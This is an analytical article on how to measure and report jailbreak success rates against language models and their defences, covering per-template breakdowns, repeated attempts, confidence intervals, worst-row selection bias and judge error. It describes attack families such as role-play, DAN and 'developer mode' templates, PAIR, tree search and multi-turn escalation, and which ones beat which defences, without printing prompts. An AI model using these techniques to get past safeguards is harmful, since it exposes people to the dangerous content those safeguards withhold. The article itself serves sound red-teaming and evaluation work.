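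Repetition alone can produce a high success rate. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request from Llama 2 7B Chat, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for a single response from the same model, using a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports success over K attempts show that the attack beats K repetitions of the unmodified request. For union coverage, a second useful baseline is the best template repeated as many times as there are templates.

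Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge independently had a 1% chance of counting each harmless response as a success, 50 harmless responses per request would produce at least one false success on about 40% of requests.

These models are all old or small, so their success rates are weak evidence about current commercial systems. But it is just as necessary to separate the effect of the template from the effect of repeated tries for any model whose responses to the same prompt vary.

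The distinction matters less to the attacker than to the developer. In the image research, an attacker may need an altered picture that works again later, and *New CleverHans Feature* warns that a lucky success against a randomised defence may not repeat. A jailbreaker, though, can keep a useful answer after getting it once, so union coverage correctly describes what an attacker gets from that many tries, whether through variety or luck.

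If the templates are specialised, a developer who blocks one is still exposed to the requests that only the others work on. If most of the gain from using many templates comes from the extra tries, limiting repeated attempts may help more than blocking templates one by one. *New CleverHans Feature* mentions banning accounts that appear to be trying many attacks, but notes that attackers with their own copy of the model can test attacks on it first and then use only the one that worked.

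## How uneven are success rates across templates in practice?

Several research groups publish attack success row by row, so readers can apply the arithmetic from the invented test to real defences. In the breakdowns below, the highest row's success rate ranges from barely above the average to more than seven times it. Only a few rows cover a single template. The others combine several templates or cover an automated method that writes a new prompt for each request.

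Unless otherwise noted, averages in this section weight every row equally. Every top row's share and several of the averages are calculated from the published success rates.

### Filters that recognise handwritten prompts

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe early evaluations, such as the 2023 studies by Shen et al. and Wei et al., as mostly covering jailbreaks written by hand and simple disguises such as encoding. To compare these older attacks with automated ones, they ran 17 attacks on nine models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama, using 160 requests.

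Three of their rows are single templates, the ones with the most votes on a jailbreak-sharing site. One of these, AIM, had an average success rate of 62% across the nine models. It succeeded on 100% of requests against DeepSeek-V3 and 99% against GPT-3.5, but on none against Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. One model's results are therefore a poor guide to which template will work best against another.

Chu and colleagues then tested 16 of the attacks against eight defences that work outside the model, such as input filters. The table shows the results for two of these defences separately and for all eight running together.

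| Defence | Average of 16 attacks | Worst attack | Top row's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 87% (LAA) | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 41% (DrAttack) | 12% |
| Prompt-Guard | 20% | 59% (TAP) | 18% |
| All eight | 6.6% | 36% (DrAttack) | 34% |

LAA, which starts from a handwritten prompt and improves it by automated search, was the strongest attack when there was no defence. Prompt-Guard, a small model that screens incoming prompts, cut LAA's success rate from 87% to 0% and stopped all three handwritten templates. But it only reduced PAIR's success rate from 64% to 56%, and that of TAP, a tree-search attack, from 65% to 59%.

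Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to label harmful text, let slightly more attacks through than Prompt-Guard on average, but the attack success rate in its worst row was 18 points lower. The two measures therefore rank the defences in opposite orders, as they did for the invented defences A and B, where the reversal was more extreme.

With all eight defences running, seven of the 16 attacks never succeeded. All seven use handwritten prompts, either directly or as a starting point. Chu and colleagues think these prompts are easy to detect because they resemble one another. If so, the seven results largely measure the same weakness, and a filter that recognises the style stops all seven. Counting them as one attack would raise the average success rate from 6.6% to 10.6%. Among the other attacks, PAIR succeeded on 16% of requests, TAP on 19%, and DrAttack, which replaces revealing phrases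 with harmless-looking ones, on 36%.

The automated attacks could typically revise a prompt up to 50 times for each request, while a fixed template got one try. Part of the gap in their success rates may come from the extra tries.

Another problem is that the 160 requests are the same ones that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised for including harmless questions. Of the ten requests in the category "Political Activities", they found only one that a model clearly could not answer without breaking OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

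JailbreakRadar's results without any attack support this criticism. The models answered 94% of the requests in the category "AI Usage Disclosure" and 3% of those about illegal activities. Under attack, they answered an average of 67% and 42%, respectively. The attacks made models much more likely to answer requests they normally refuse but less likely to answer requests they normally accept, perhaps because the disguises made harmless questions look suspicious. These effects partly cancelled out, so the success rate over all requests rose only from 42% to about 52%.

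Prompt-Guard's complete success against LAA doesn't depend much on this, because the filter stopped LAA's prompts whatever requests they contained. But the other rates and the ranking of the attacks could change considerably in a test that used only clearly harmful requests.

### A defence with one weak row

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe DoubtProbe, a defence that breaks a prompt into labelled parts, rebuilds the request from those parts alone, and blocks it if important content is missing. In a second check, a language model judges whether the original prompt is harmful. They compared DoubtProbe with other defences on Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, using nine sets of ready-made prompts.

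| Defence | Average of nine sets | Worst set | Top row's share | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 83.0% (ARS) | 39% | 0.1% |
| Goal Prioritization | 6.0% | 32.6% (DAN) | 60% | 5.4% |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3% | 24.9% (DAN) | 83% | 1.9% |
| LlamaGuard2 | 2.6% | 13.9% (DAN) | 59% | 59.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 0.4% | 1.5% (DAN) | 41% | 96.4% |

DoubtProbe reduced the success rate of ARS, an attack that searches for prompts at random, from 83% to 0%. Six of the nine sets never succeeded against it, and two others succeeded less than 5% of the time. The remaining set contains 390 prompts in the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) style, which mostly rely on role-play. DoubtProbe only lowered their success rate from 42.8% to 24.9%. The DAN set accounts for 83% of the sum of the nine success rates, the same share as template X has for the invented defence A.

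Two of the nine sets lower DoubtProbe's average attack success rate but barely test the defence. One contains harmful requests with no template, and these succeeded only 5% of the time even without a defence. The other contains handwritten jailbreaks that never worked on the undefended model. Without these two sets, DoubtProbe's average is 4.3%.

The summary by attack family hides more of the problem. Yin and colleagues report a 12.4% success rate for manual attacks against DoubtProbe, which is the average of 24.9% for DAN and zero for the handwritten set. The handwritten set scores zero against every defence in their comparison, so the family average is always half the DAN rate. They do acknowledge that manual attacks remain the hardest for DoubtProbe, and their full table lists the DAN rate separately.

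The DAN row itself combines several templates with several harmful questions, so its 24.9% could hide a template that succeeds every time.

SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of a prompt and combines the results, has the lowest attack success rate both on average and for the worst-case template. It also refuses about 96% of harmless requests. A system that refuses nearly everything will have low attack success for nearly any template, so SmoothLLM's low worst-case rate has little practical value.

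### The same defence on different models

A defence that leaves attack success rates similar across templates on one model may not do so on another. TERM, a defence from 2026, tracks how widely the model spreads its attention while writing a response. If the spread stays well above its level when the model was reading the prompt, TERM weakens or reverses the changes that one layer makes to the model's internal state.

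In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the defence against seven attacks. One is the AIM template, and most of the others are automated methods or kinds of disguise. The paper reports the share of attacks the defence stopped, so the success rates below are 100% minus its figures.

| Model | Average without TERM | Average with TERM | Worst row without TERM | Worst row with TERM | Top row's share with TERM |
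|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% | 1.6% | 100% | 4% | 36% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.7% | 10.7% | 100% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.4% | 4.4% | 31% | 28% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3% | 20.9% | 76% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.0% | 15.4% | 70% | 66% | 61% |

On Gemma-2 the rates are fairly even. Six of the seven lie between 8% and 17%, and the other is zero, so the 10.7% average is a reasonable summary. On Qwen2.5 the most successful attack accounts for a larger share of the total, but no attack succeeds more than 4% of the time, so the unevenness hardly matters.

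Dang and colleagues focused on three models, including these two, and the results on some additional models look quite different. On the last three models in the table, the attack with the highest success rate is ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task. With TERM, the average attack success rate on Qwen3.5-9B is 4.4%, but ReNeLLM succeeds 28% of the time and accounts for 90% of the sum of the seven attacks' success rates. The model already resisted the other six attacks without TERM, so the unevenness comes mainly from the model's own training.

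On Qwen3-14B, TERM lowered the average attack success rate by more than six percentage points, while the rate for ReNeLLM, the most successful attack, rose from 76% to 79%. That rise may be due to chance, but TERM clearly didn't fix the worst case.

Some of the other defences in the comparison are even more uneven. On Llama 3.1, Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical have average attack success rates of 23.4% and 24.3%, but their highest rates against a single attack are 56% and 90%. CAST stopped AIM and another attack completely but failed every time against requests written in a cipher.

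### Three Claude models and four attack families

The prompts in these defence papers often come from collections that developers may have seen. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's test of three recent Anthropic models, includes attacks that generate new prompts for the target model. It counts a response as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classify it as harmful. As before, success rates are calculated per attempt.

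All four rows are families or methods. The study used tree search (TAP), PAIR, the six fixed disguises and one-shot persuasion. In one-shot persuasion, an attacking model rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without first seeing a response.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
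| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Average of the rows | 4.8% | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| Top row's share | 44% | 49% | 53% |

The worst row is only about twice the average for the first two models and almost equal to it for Fable 5.1. Pooling the attempts would make the results look much more uneven. Fixed disguises make up 70% of all attempts against Opus 4.8, so dividing total successes by total attempts gives 2.0%, less than a quarter of the tree-search rate.

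The averages in the table aren't comparable across the three models because Fable 5.1 wasn't tested on the fixed disguises, which would almost certainly have lowered its average. Franco compares the models only on tree search and persuasion, which were used on all three with the same 7,826 requests. The attack success rate was highest for the newest model, Fable 5.1, at 8.19%, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5.

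Tree search has the highest success rate on every model, but its lead over persuasion varies widely. Persuasion succeeded 8% as often as tree search against Fable 5, 35% as often against Opus 4.8, and 87% as often against Fable 5.1. The study at one point calls persuasion the strongest attack on Fable 5.1, but it reports 597 successes for persuasion and 685 for tree search.

It is uncertain whether PAIR or tree search is the strongest attack on Fable 5. A software bug stopped the PAIR run after 27 of the 55 subcategories of harm, and the missing subcategories include some where tree search did well. In three harm categories, the published rates and counts imply that both attacks faced the same requests. On those requests, PAIR succeeded 156 times and tree search 117 times. PAIR may therefore be the stronger attack, although it could send up to 96 prompts for each request, in eight parallel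 streams of twelve.

The most successful attack also varies with the kind of request. Against Opus 4.8, PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of cybersecurity requests and tree search on 11.4%. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded on 15.7% of criminal and economic requests and tree search on 11.3%. An attacker who matches the method to the request can therefore succeed more often than one who uses the best single method for every request.

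Success rates varied more by type of request than between the two matched attacks, so a breakdown by attack alone would not show the following weaknesses. For Fable 5.1, 45.6% of attempts in the psychological manipulation subcategory succeeded, compared with 8.19% overall. For Opus 4.8, the highest rate was 26.7%, for phishing and ransomware, compared with 5.76% overall.

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate however many judges have to agree, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on that number. If two votes are enough, Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1, at 9.91% against 9.75%. One of the five judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20% of the possible successes it reviewed, while the other four each confirmed between 58% and 67%. Four votes therefore probably often meant that every judge except Gemini agreed.

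Franco also used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. He argues that a better attacker should improve all attacks by a similar amount, whereas persuasion's success rate rose about eighteenfold between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and tree search's less than doubled. But a better attacker may help one-shot persuasion more, because tree search can recover from a poor first prompt. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle this, but nobody has done so yet.

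The models differ in how often they reply. On the matched subset, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Among attempts that got a response, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Persuasion succeeded 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of the time, respectively.

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search comes almost entirely from empty responses, but its advantage under persuasion remains when empty responses are excluded. The original rates are still the right measure of attack success, because an attack that gets an empty response has failed. The study used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5 also returns empty responses to harmless ones.

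### Strategies that unfold over a conversation

The breakdowns so far mostly cover single prompts. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) also tested conversations in which the attacker responds to refusals. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection. The report also gives little detail about how Cisco judged success.

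The researchers sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. The table shows eight of the 15 models. The single-turn figures for Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite come from subtracting the published difference between the two tests from the multi-turn figures.

| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate |
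|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite had one of the highest single-turn attack success rates and the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. Gemini 3 Pro had a much lower single-turn rate than Nova 2 Lite but a much higher multi-turn rate. Ranking the models by single-turn rate would give a very different order from ranking them by multi-turn rate.

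The two tests used different prompts and covered different kinds of request, so longer conversations don't fully explain the change in ranking. Cisco also chose many of its prompts because they were known to work well. Conley and Chang say their rates for particular kinds of attack shouldn't be used to estimate what happens in real use.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* lists the five strategies in the multi-turn results: role-play, ambiguous context, reframing a refused request, splitting a request into smaller parts, and gradual escalation. Conley and Chang report that average success across the 15 models ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Role-play's share of the five rates' sum must therefore be between 21% and 27%, close to the 20% it would be if all five rates were equal.

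This is the most even distribution in the section, but the evenness may come from averaging over 15 models. If one model is weak against role-play and another against gradual escalation, the two attacks can have similar average success rates even though each model is clearly weaker against one of them.

Conley and Chang also emphasise that, within each strategy, the gap between the most and least vulnerable model was between 79.5 and 89.3 points. The gap is 80.4 points for all strategies together, so the large gaps within each strategy mostly reflect that some models are much weaker than others. A model whose own rates differ greatly between strategies would be stronger evidence for their conclusion that an overall rate can hide important differences between strategies. They report that even the models with low overall rates vary noticeably in this way, but with only about 90 attacks per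 model and strategy, a measured rate of 20% could be off by eight points in either direction.

Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn attack success rate was almost 45 points lower when reasoning was turned on, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers. That difference is larger than the average gap between the strongest and weakest attack strategies, which was about 10 points.

Cisco breaks down its single-turn results by what it calls procedures, which are closer to templates. The most successful, "Imposter AI", worked 37.5% of the time across all the models, followed by "Soft Paraphrase" at 29.2% and "System Prompts" at 27.7%. The published figures imply an overall single-turn average of between 17% and 22%, so "Imposter AI" succeeded roughly twice as often as the average. The reported gap of just over 14 points suggests that the tenth procedure was still above 20% or not far below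 it, and so that no single procedure dominated.

### Differences in wording

None of these breakdowns changes only the wording while keeping the strategy fixed. Franco combines six different disguises in one row, and the DAN row in the DoubtProbe test mixes templates. PAIR and tree search write new text for each request but don't record which changes in wording matter.

Two of the three handwritten templates in JailbreakRadar are, judging by their names, versions of the same idea, that the model is in a special "developer mode". Each has an average success rate of 43% over the nine models. Against GPT-4, the first succeeded on 8% of requests and the second on 51%. Against GPT-3.5, the first did better, with 73% compared with 53% for the second.

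With 160 requests per template, a difference of 43 points is far too large to be chance. Combining the two templates in one row would give about 30% for GPT-4 and hide that one worked six times as often as the other. Two templates with the same premise, and the same average across models, can therefore perform very differently against a particular model. The cause of the gap is unclear, because the two may differ in length, instructions and tone as well as in wording.

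## How should results be broken down by template, and how far can the worst row be trusted?

A useful breakdown gives each template its own row, with enough detail for a reader to tell a real weakness from a lucky run or a judging error.

### A model table

The table below shows an invented test of one defence. Every template faces the same 50 requests, with one response for each.

| Template | Family | Requests | Attempts | Successes | Rate | 95% interval | Attempt budget | Judge |
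|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Role-play | 50 | 50 | 6 | 12% | 4.5–24.3% | 1 | J1 |
| T2 | Role-play | 50 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.1–10.6% | 1 | J1 |
| T3 | Authority | 50 | 50 | 3 | 6% | 1.3–16.5% | 1 | J1 |
| T4 | Encoded text | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0–7.1% | 1 | J1 |
| None | Baseline | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0–7.1% | 1 | J1 |

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Average rate, T1 to T4 | 5% |
| Worst-template rate, same 50 requests | 12% (T1) |
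| T1 on 50 new requests | 6% |
| Union coverage, T1 to T4 | 16% (8 of 50) |

The average leaves out the baseline.

Each identifier should refer to one text with fixed settings, because a row that combines settings can hide large differences between them. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* cites an earlier paper on an attack that disguises requests as code, which reported a 24% success rate against Claude 2 with one programming language and 74% with another.

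The attempt budget needs its own column because it can differ between rows and change their order. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna, one that wraps the request in layers of fiction and one that has a model rewrite the request repeatedly. At first, the fiction attack got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. The rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%.

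The researchers then gave the fiction attack five responses and cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds. The fiction attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%, so rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. The rewriting attack lost both responses and starting points, so we can't tell from this experiment which loss hurt it more. The second comparison was still unequal, because rewriting also needs model calls to revise and check its prompts.

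A caption should describe the target model's set-up, because it can affect the attack success rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the same automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with small changes to the chat template, the numerical precision and the characters the attack could use. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but was 47% with no system message. A careful researcher might have chosen any of these set-ups.

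### Publishing the results but not the templates

Testers can report every column without publishing the text of any template. They can also publish the full grid of successes and failures under coded names, which lets readers work out union coverage and the overlap between templates. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends keeping the outcome for every request, partly so that readers can see which requests a model already answers without an attack.

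Coded names matter most for templates that are already public. If a table lists a well-known jailbreak by name with a 90% success rate, attackers know which one to look up. Testers can use a code until the developer has fixed the problem, then reveal the name.

The drawback is that outsiders have to take the coded rows on trust. Testers can partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each template, a short string computed from the text that can't practically be turned back into the original. If the testers later show the template to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The testers should add a long random string to the template before hashing it, or attackers could hash known jailbreaks and look for a match. The auditor could also rerun the worst row.

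An automated attack generates a new prompt for each request, so it has no fixed text to hash. For these attacks, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* says researchers should record the code version, the settings, and every prompt and response in order. An auditor could examine that record privately.

### What 50 requests can show

Template T4 succeeded on none of its 50 requests, but this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5.8%, using a one-sided 95% bound. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes on 50 requests is (1 − p)^50, which is 5% when p is about 5.8%.

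This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of requests, which gives 6% here. To bring the bound below 1%, testers would need 299 requests with no successes.

The bound is weaker for a whole table. Suppose 20 templates each score 0 out of 50, and a developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that all 20 true rates are below some limit. A simple way is to divide the 5% chance of error equally among the rows, which leaves 0.25% for each and gives a limit of 11.3%.

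Testers can calculate the two-sided intervals in the model table exactly with the standard Clopper–Pearson method. For T1, the lower end is the true rate at which six or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which six or fewer would. T4's upper end is 7.1%, slightly above the one-sided bound, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

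Beyer and colleagues use the same method to argue that jailbreak datasets are too small. Common datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only 40, 50 or 100 of them. Few papers report intervals. With 75 successes on 150 requests, the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and Beyer and colleagues add that the real uncertainty is probably much larger because people's actual requests won't resemble those in the dataset.

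They also acknowledge the case for small datasets. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model queries per request, and a small sample is enough when the effect is large. A template that succeeds on 45 of 50 requests has an interval of 78% to 97%, which is enough to show that the defence has failed against it. Small samples are a much bigger problem for a developer who wants to show that the success rate in every row is low.

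### Why the highest row tends to be too high

T1 has the highest success rate in the model table, but that may only be by chance. Suppose a defence has no weak spot, and all 20 templates have the same true success rate of 5%. The testers try each template on 50 requests.

A single template has a 3.8% chance of succeeding on six or more requests, which would appear in the table as 12% or higher. If the rows are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.038)^20, or about 54%. The highest row shows 11.4% on average, more than double the true rate. In practice, the rows share the same easy and hard requests, so their success rates tend to rise and fall together, and the highest row exaggerates the true rate somewhat less.

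The usual interval doesn't correct for this, because it assumes the testers chose the row before seeing the results. In about 21% of these tests, the highest row has seven or more successes. The 95% interval for seven successes starts at 5.8%, so it excludes the true rate of 5%.

A template can rank worst partly by luck, so testers should choose the worst template on one set of requests and measure it on another. In the model table, T1 succeeded on 12% of the first 50 requests and 6% of the next 50. The 6% figure is the better estimate of T1's true rate because luck on the first set didn't affect it. Testers should split the requests at random within each category of harm, so that one half isn't easier than the other.

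Splitting leaves fewer requests for the selection, so the testers may pick the wrong template, and the second figure then underestimates the true worst-template rate. The first figure overestimates it on average, so publishing both gives a rough range. Testers can also swap the two halves, repeat the procedure and average the results, which uses all the data.

In the example with 20 identical templates, though, the chance that luck lifts any row to 20% is only about 0.3%. Selecting the highest row matters when it is a few points above the rest, but it can't make a harmless template look like template X, which succeeded on 90 of 100 requests against the invented defence A.

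### Choosing a jailbreak to compare models

Selection causes a different problem when testers use one jailbreak to compare several models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. According to the trade publication GovConExec, the DeepSeek models responded to 94% of malicious jailbreak prompts, compared with 8% for the American models.

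A difference of 86 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size could depend on the choice of jailbreak. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the AIM template succeeded on every request against DeepSeek-V3 and on none against Llama 3. Testers who used only AIM would have found a gap of 100 points. If they had used a template that works well on Llama 3, they could have found a much smaller gap or even a reversed one.

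To interpret a comparison like CAISI's, a reader needs to know how many jailbreaks the evaluators tried and which models they used to choose among them. A fairer comparison would find each model's worst template from the same list, then test it on new requests. If the aim is to estimate the danger from one popular jailbreak, using the same template on every model is reasonable, but the result isn't a worst case for any of them.

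### How much one response can tell

Each cell in the model table depends on one response, and another response to the same prompt might have given a different result. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how often this happens. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts, and drew ten responses to each from 20 open-weight models. A language model scored every response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

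For most prompts, all ten scores were the same. But nearly one in five prompts received both a 0 (complete failure) and a 1 (complete success), and for about a quarter, the scores ranged by at least 0.75. Some of this variation may come from the judge, which can score similar responses differently.

Angell and colleagues report the mean and the maximum of the ten scores for each prompt. The mean estimates what an attacker gets from a single try. The maximum is a version of success within K attempts, so it belongs in a table with an attempt budget of ten.

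Extra responses per request make a template's success rate more precise, but by less than the number of attempts would suggest. Suppose a template always works on 10 of 50 requests and never on the other 40. Ten responses per request give 100 successes in 500 attempts, a rate of 20%. If a tester treats the 500 attempts as independent, the standard error (the typical sampling error) is 1.8 points. The correct figure is 5.7 points, because the test still contains only 50 requests. Testers should therefore base the confidence interval on variation between requests.

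When the number of responses is limited, new requests are more useful than repeats if the target almost always gives the same result for a prompt. If results vary widely between responses to the same prompt, repeats help show whether a template works reliably on particular requests. But for estimating a template's average success rate, one response to each of 500 requests is at least as precise as ten responses to each of 50.

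### Covering many templates at lower cost

The number of responses needed for a complete grid grows quickly. Angell and colleagues' design required about two million across the 20 models. Even a test of 100 templates on 200 requests takes 20,000 responses for each defence.

The simplest way to reduce the number of responses needed is to test in two stages. The testers first try all 100 templates on 20 requests each, which takes 2,000 responses. They then try the ten most successful templates on 200 new requests each, which takes another 2,000. The total is a fifth of what the full grid requires, and using new requests also removes the selection effect.

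The first stage will almost certainly find a template that works half the time, but it's less reliable for weak ones. A template with a true success rate of 5% has a 36% chance of never succeeding on 20 requests. If the developer needs to rule out rates that low, a two-stage test doesn't save much.

Another approach is to test each template on a random part of the request list and estimate the missing cells with a statistical model. One suitable model comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty even when students answer different questions. Here the templates take the place of the students, and the requests take the place of the questions. If pᵢⱼ is the chance that template i works on request j, the model is

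ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = tᵢ − dⱼ

where tᵢ is the strength of the template and dⱼ is the difficulty of the request. For 100 templates and 200 requests, the testers estimate 300 numbers instead of 20,000. They can then estimate every template's average rate and how widely those rates are spread.

This method is better suited to estimating the spread across templates than the worst row. The formula assumes that a request that is hard for one template is hard for all, so it can't represent a template that works only on cybersecurity requests. Estimates from sparse data also often pull extreme rates towards the middle, which would hide the template testers most need to find. Testers can use the model to choose which templates to test in full, but the worst-template rate should come from actual responses.

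Testers can also use fewer requests. Beyer and colleagues point to research in which 100 carefully selected questions were enough to estimate closely how models would score on a general-knowledge test of more than 15,000. However, that research measured ordinary ability. A set of requests chosen to reproduce the average attack success rate could leave out the few on which an unusual template works.

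### What a judge's mistakes do to a row

So far, the calculations have assumed that the judge is always right. In reality it can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. If a template's true success rate is a, its expected reported rate is

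TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

If a template's true attack success rate is 2%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, the reported rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 98%, or 11.6%. About five in six of the reported successes are false.

The same judge would understate a very high success rate. Against defence A, template X's true rate of 90% would be measured as 82%, while the measured rate for each of the other 19 templates would rise from 1% to 10.8%. The average would go from 5.45% to 14.4%, and template X's share of all successes would fall from 83% to 29%. The defence would therefore look worse overall, and its main weakness would stand out less.

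If testers know the judge's error rates, they can reverse the formula:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the figures above, this gives (11.6% − 10%) / 80%, which is the true rate of 2%. But the correction works poorly for low rates because the result depends heavily on the FPR. Suppose the testers estimated the FPR by checking 100 failed attacks by hand and found that the judge had counted ten as successes. The 95% interval for the FPR is then 4.9% to 17.6%. The corrected success rate would be 7.9% at the lower end and negative at the upper end.

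When a row has few reported successes, it's easier to have people read them all. This removes the false successes without any formula, but the testers still need to check a sample of the failures to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

False positives add up in union coverage, as they do over repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes and its mistakes are independent, 20 useless templates would together appear to get answers to about a third of the requests.

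### Error rates that differ between templates

A judge with the same error rates for every template would distort the figures but usually keep the templates in the right order, while one whose error rates vary between templates can also change the order. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%. Overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a comparison is fair.

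The same thing can happen with two templates. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, and the model may respond with confused or invented material that a judge mistakes for harmful help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *JailMeter*. Attacks can make the model add text unrelated to the original request, and they found that this text interferes with language-model judges. Their judge, also called JailMeter, first extracts the relevant parts of the response and then decides whether they answer the request.

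Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million responses. The resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. The comparison doesn't show which judge was right, but a difference that large could easily change which template is in the worst row.

A defence can also affect the judge's accuracy. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which a judge wrongly counted more failures for models with a defence called circuit breakers than for models without it. Testers who compared those models without checking the responses would have underestimated the defence.

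In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges against human labels on two sets of responses. One set, compiled by Huang and colleagues, contains 330 responses without an obvious refusal, of which people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The table gives the error rates implied by Mu's results on this set for three of the judges. The last column applies them to a template with a true rate of 2%.

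| Judge | Real successes caught | Failures wrongly counted | Reported rate if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 89% | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 75% | 11.7% | 12.9% |

JADES splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. StrongREJECT checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is. JailbreakBench's judge gives a single overall verdict. Mu suggests that these differences explain why the more structured methods match people's judgements more closely.

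These error rates are probably too high for many templates, because the set leaves out obvious refusals, which judges rarely mistake for successes. A template that mostly produces plain refusals should have a much lower false positive rate. The figures are more relevant to a template that mostly produces long, evasive or confused answers. Testers therefore have another reason to measure the judge's errors separately for each template, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

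A judge's measured accuracy also depends on who tests it and how. Huang and colleagues reported 97.27% accuracy for JailMeter on their own set. In Mu's test on the same set, JADES was the most accurate judge at 95.2%, so JailMeter must have scored lower. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same language model, which may explain the difference. Mu also warns that each of the two sets comes from a group that designed one of the judges, and that the group's idea of success may have influenced both its set and its judge.

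People also don't always define success the same way. Huang and colleagues required a complete answer. The other set in Mu's test has a separate label for partial success, which Mu counted as success. A template that usually gets half an answer would have a low true rate under one definition and a high one under the other. A table should state which definition its judge uses.

### Three judges and three different worst rows

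*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much this can matter in one test. Its main experiment used eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests and three judges. The first judge counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, and the third was Qwen3-30B, a language model given StrongREJECT's scoring instructions.

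The table shows the results for three of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Scoring instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Layers of fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

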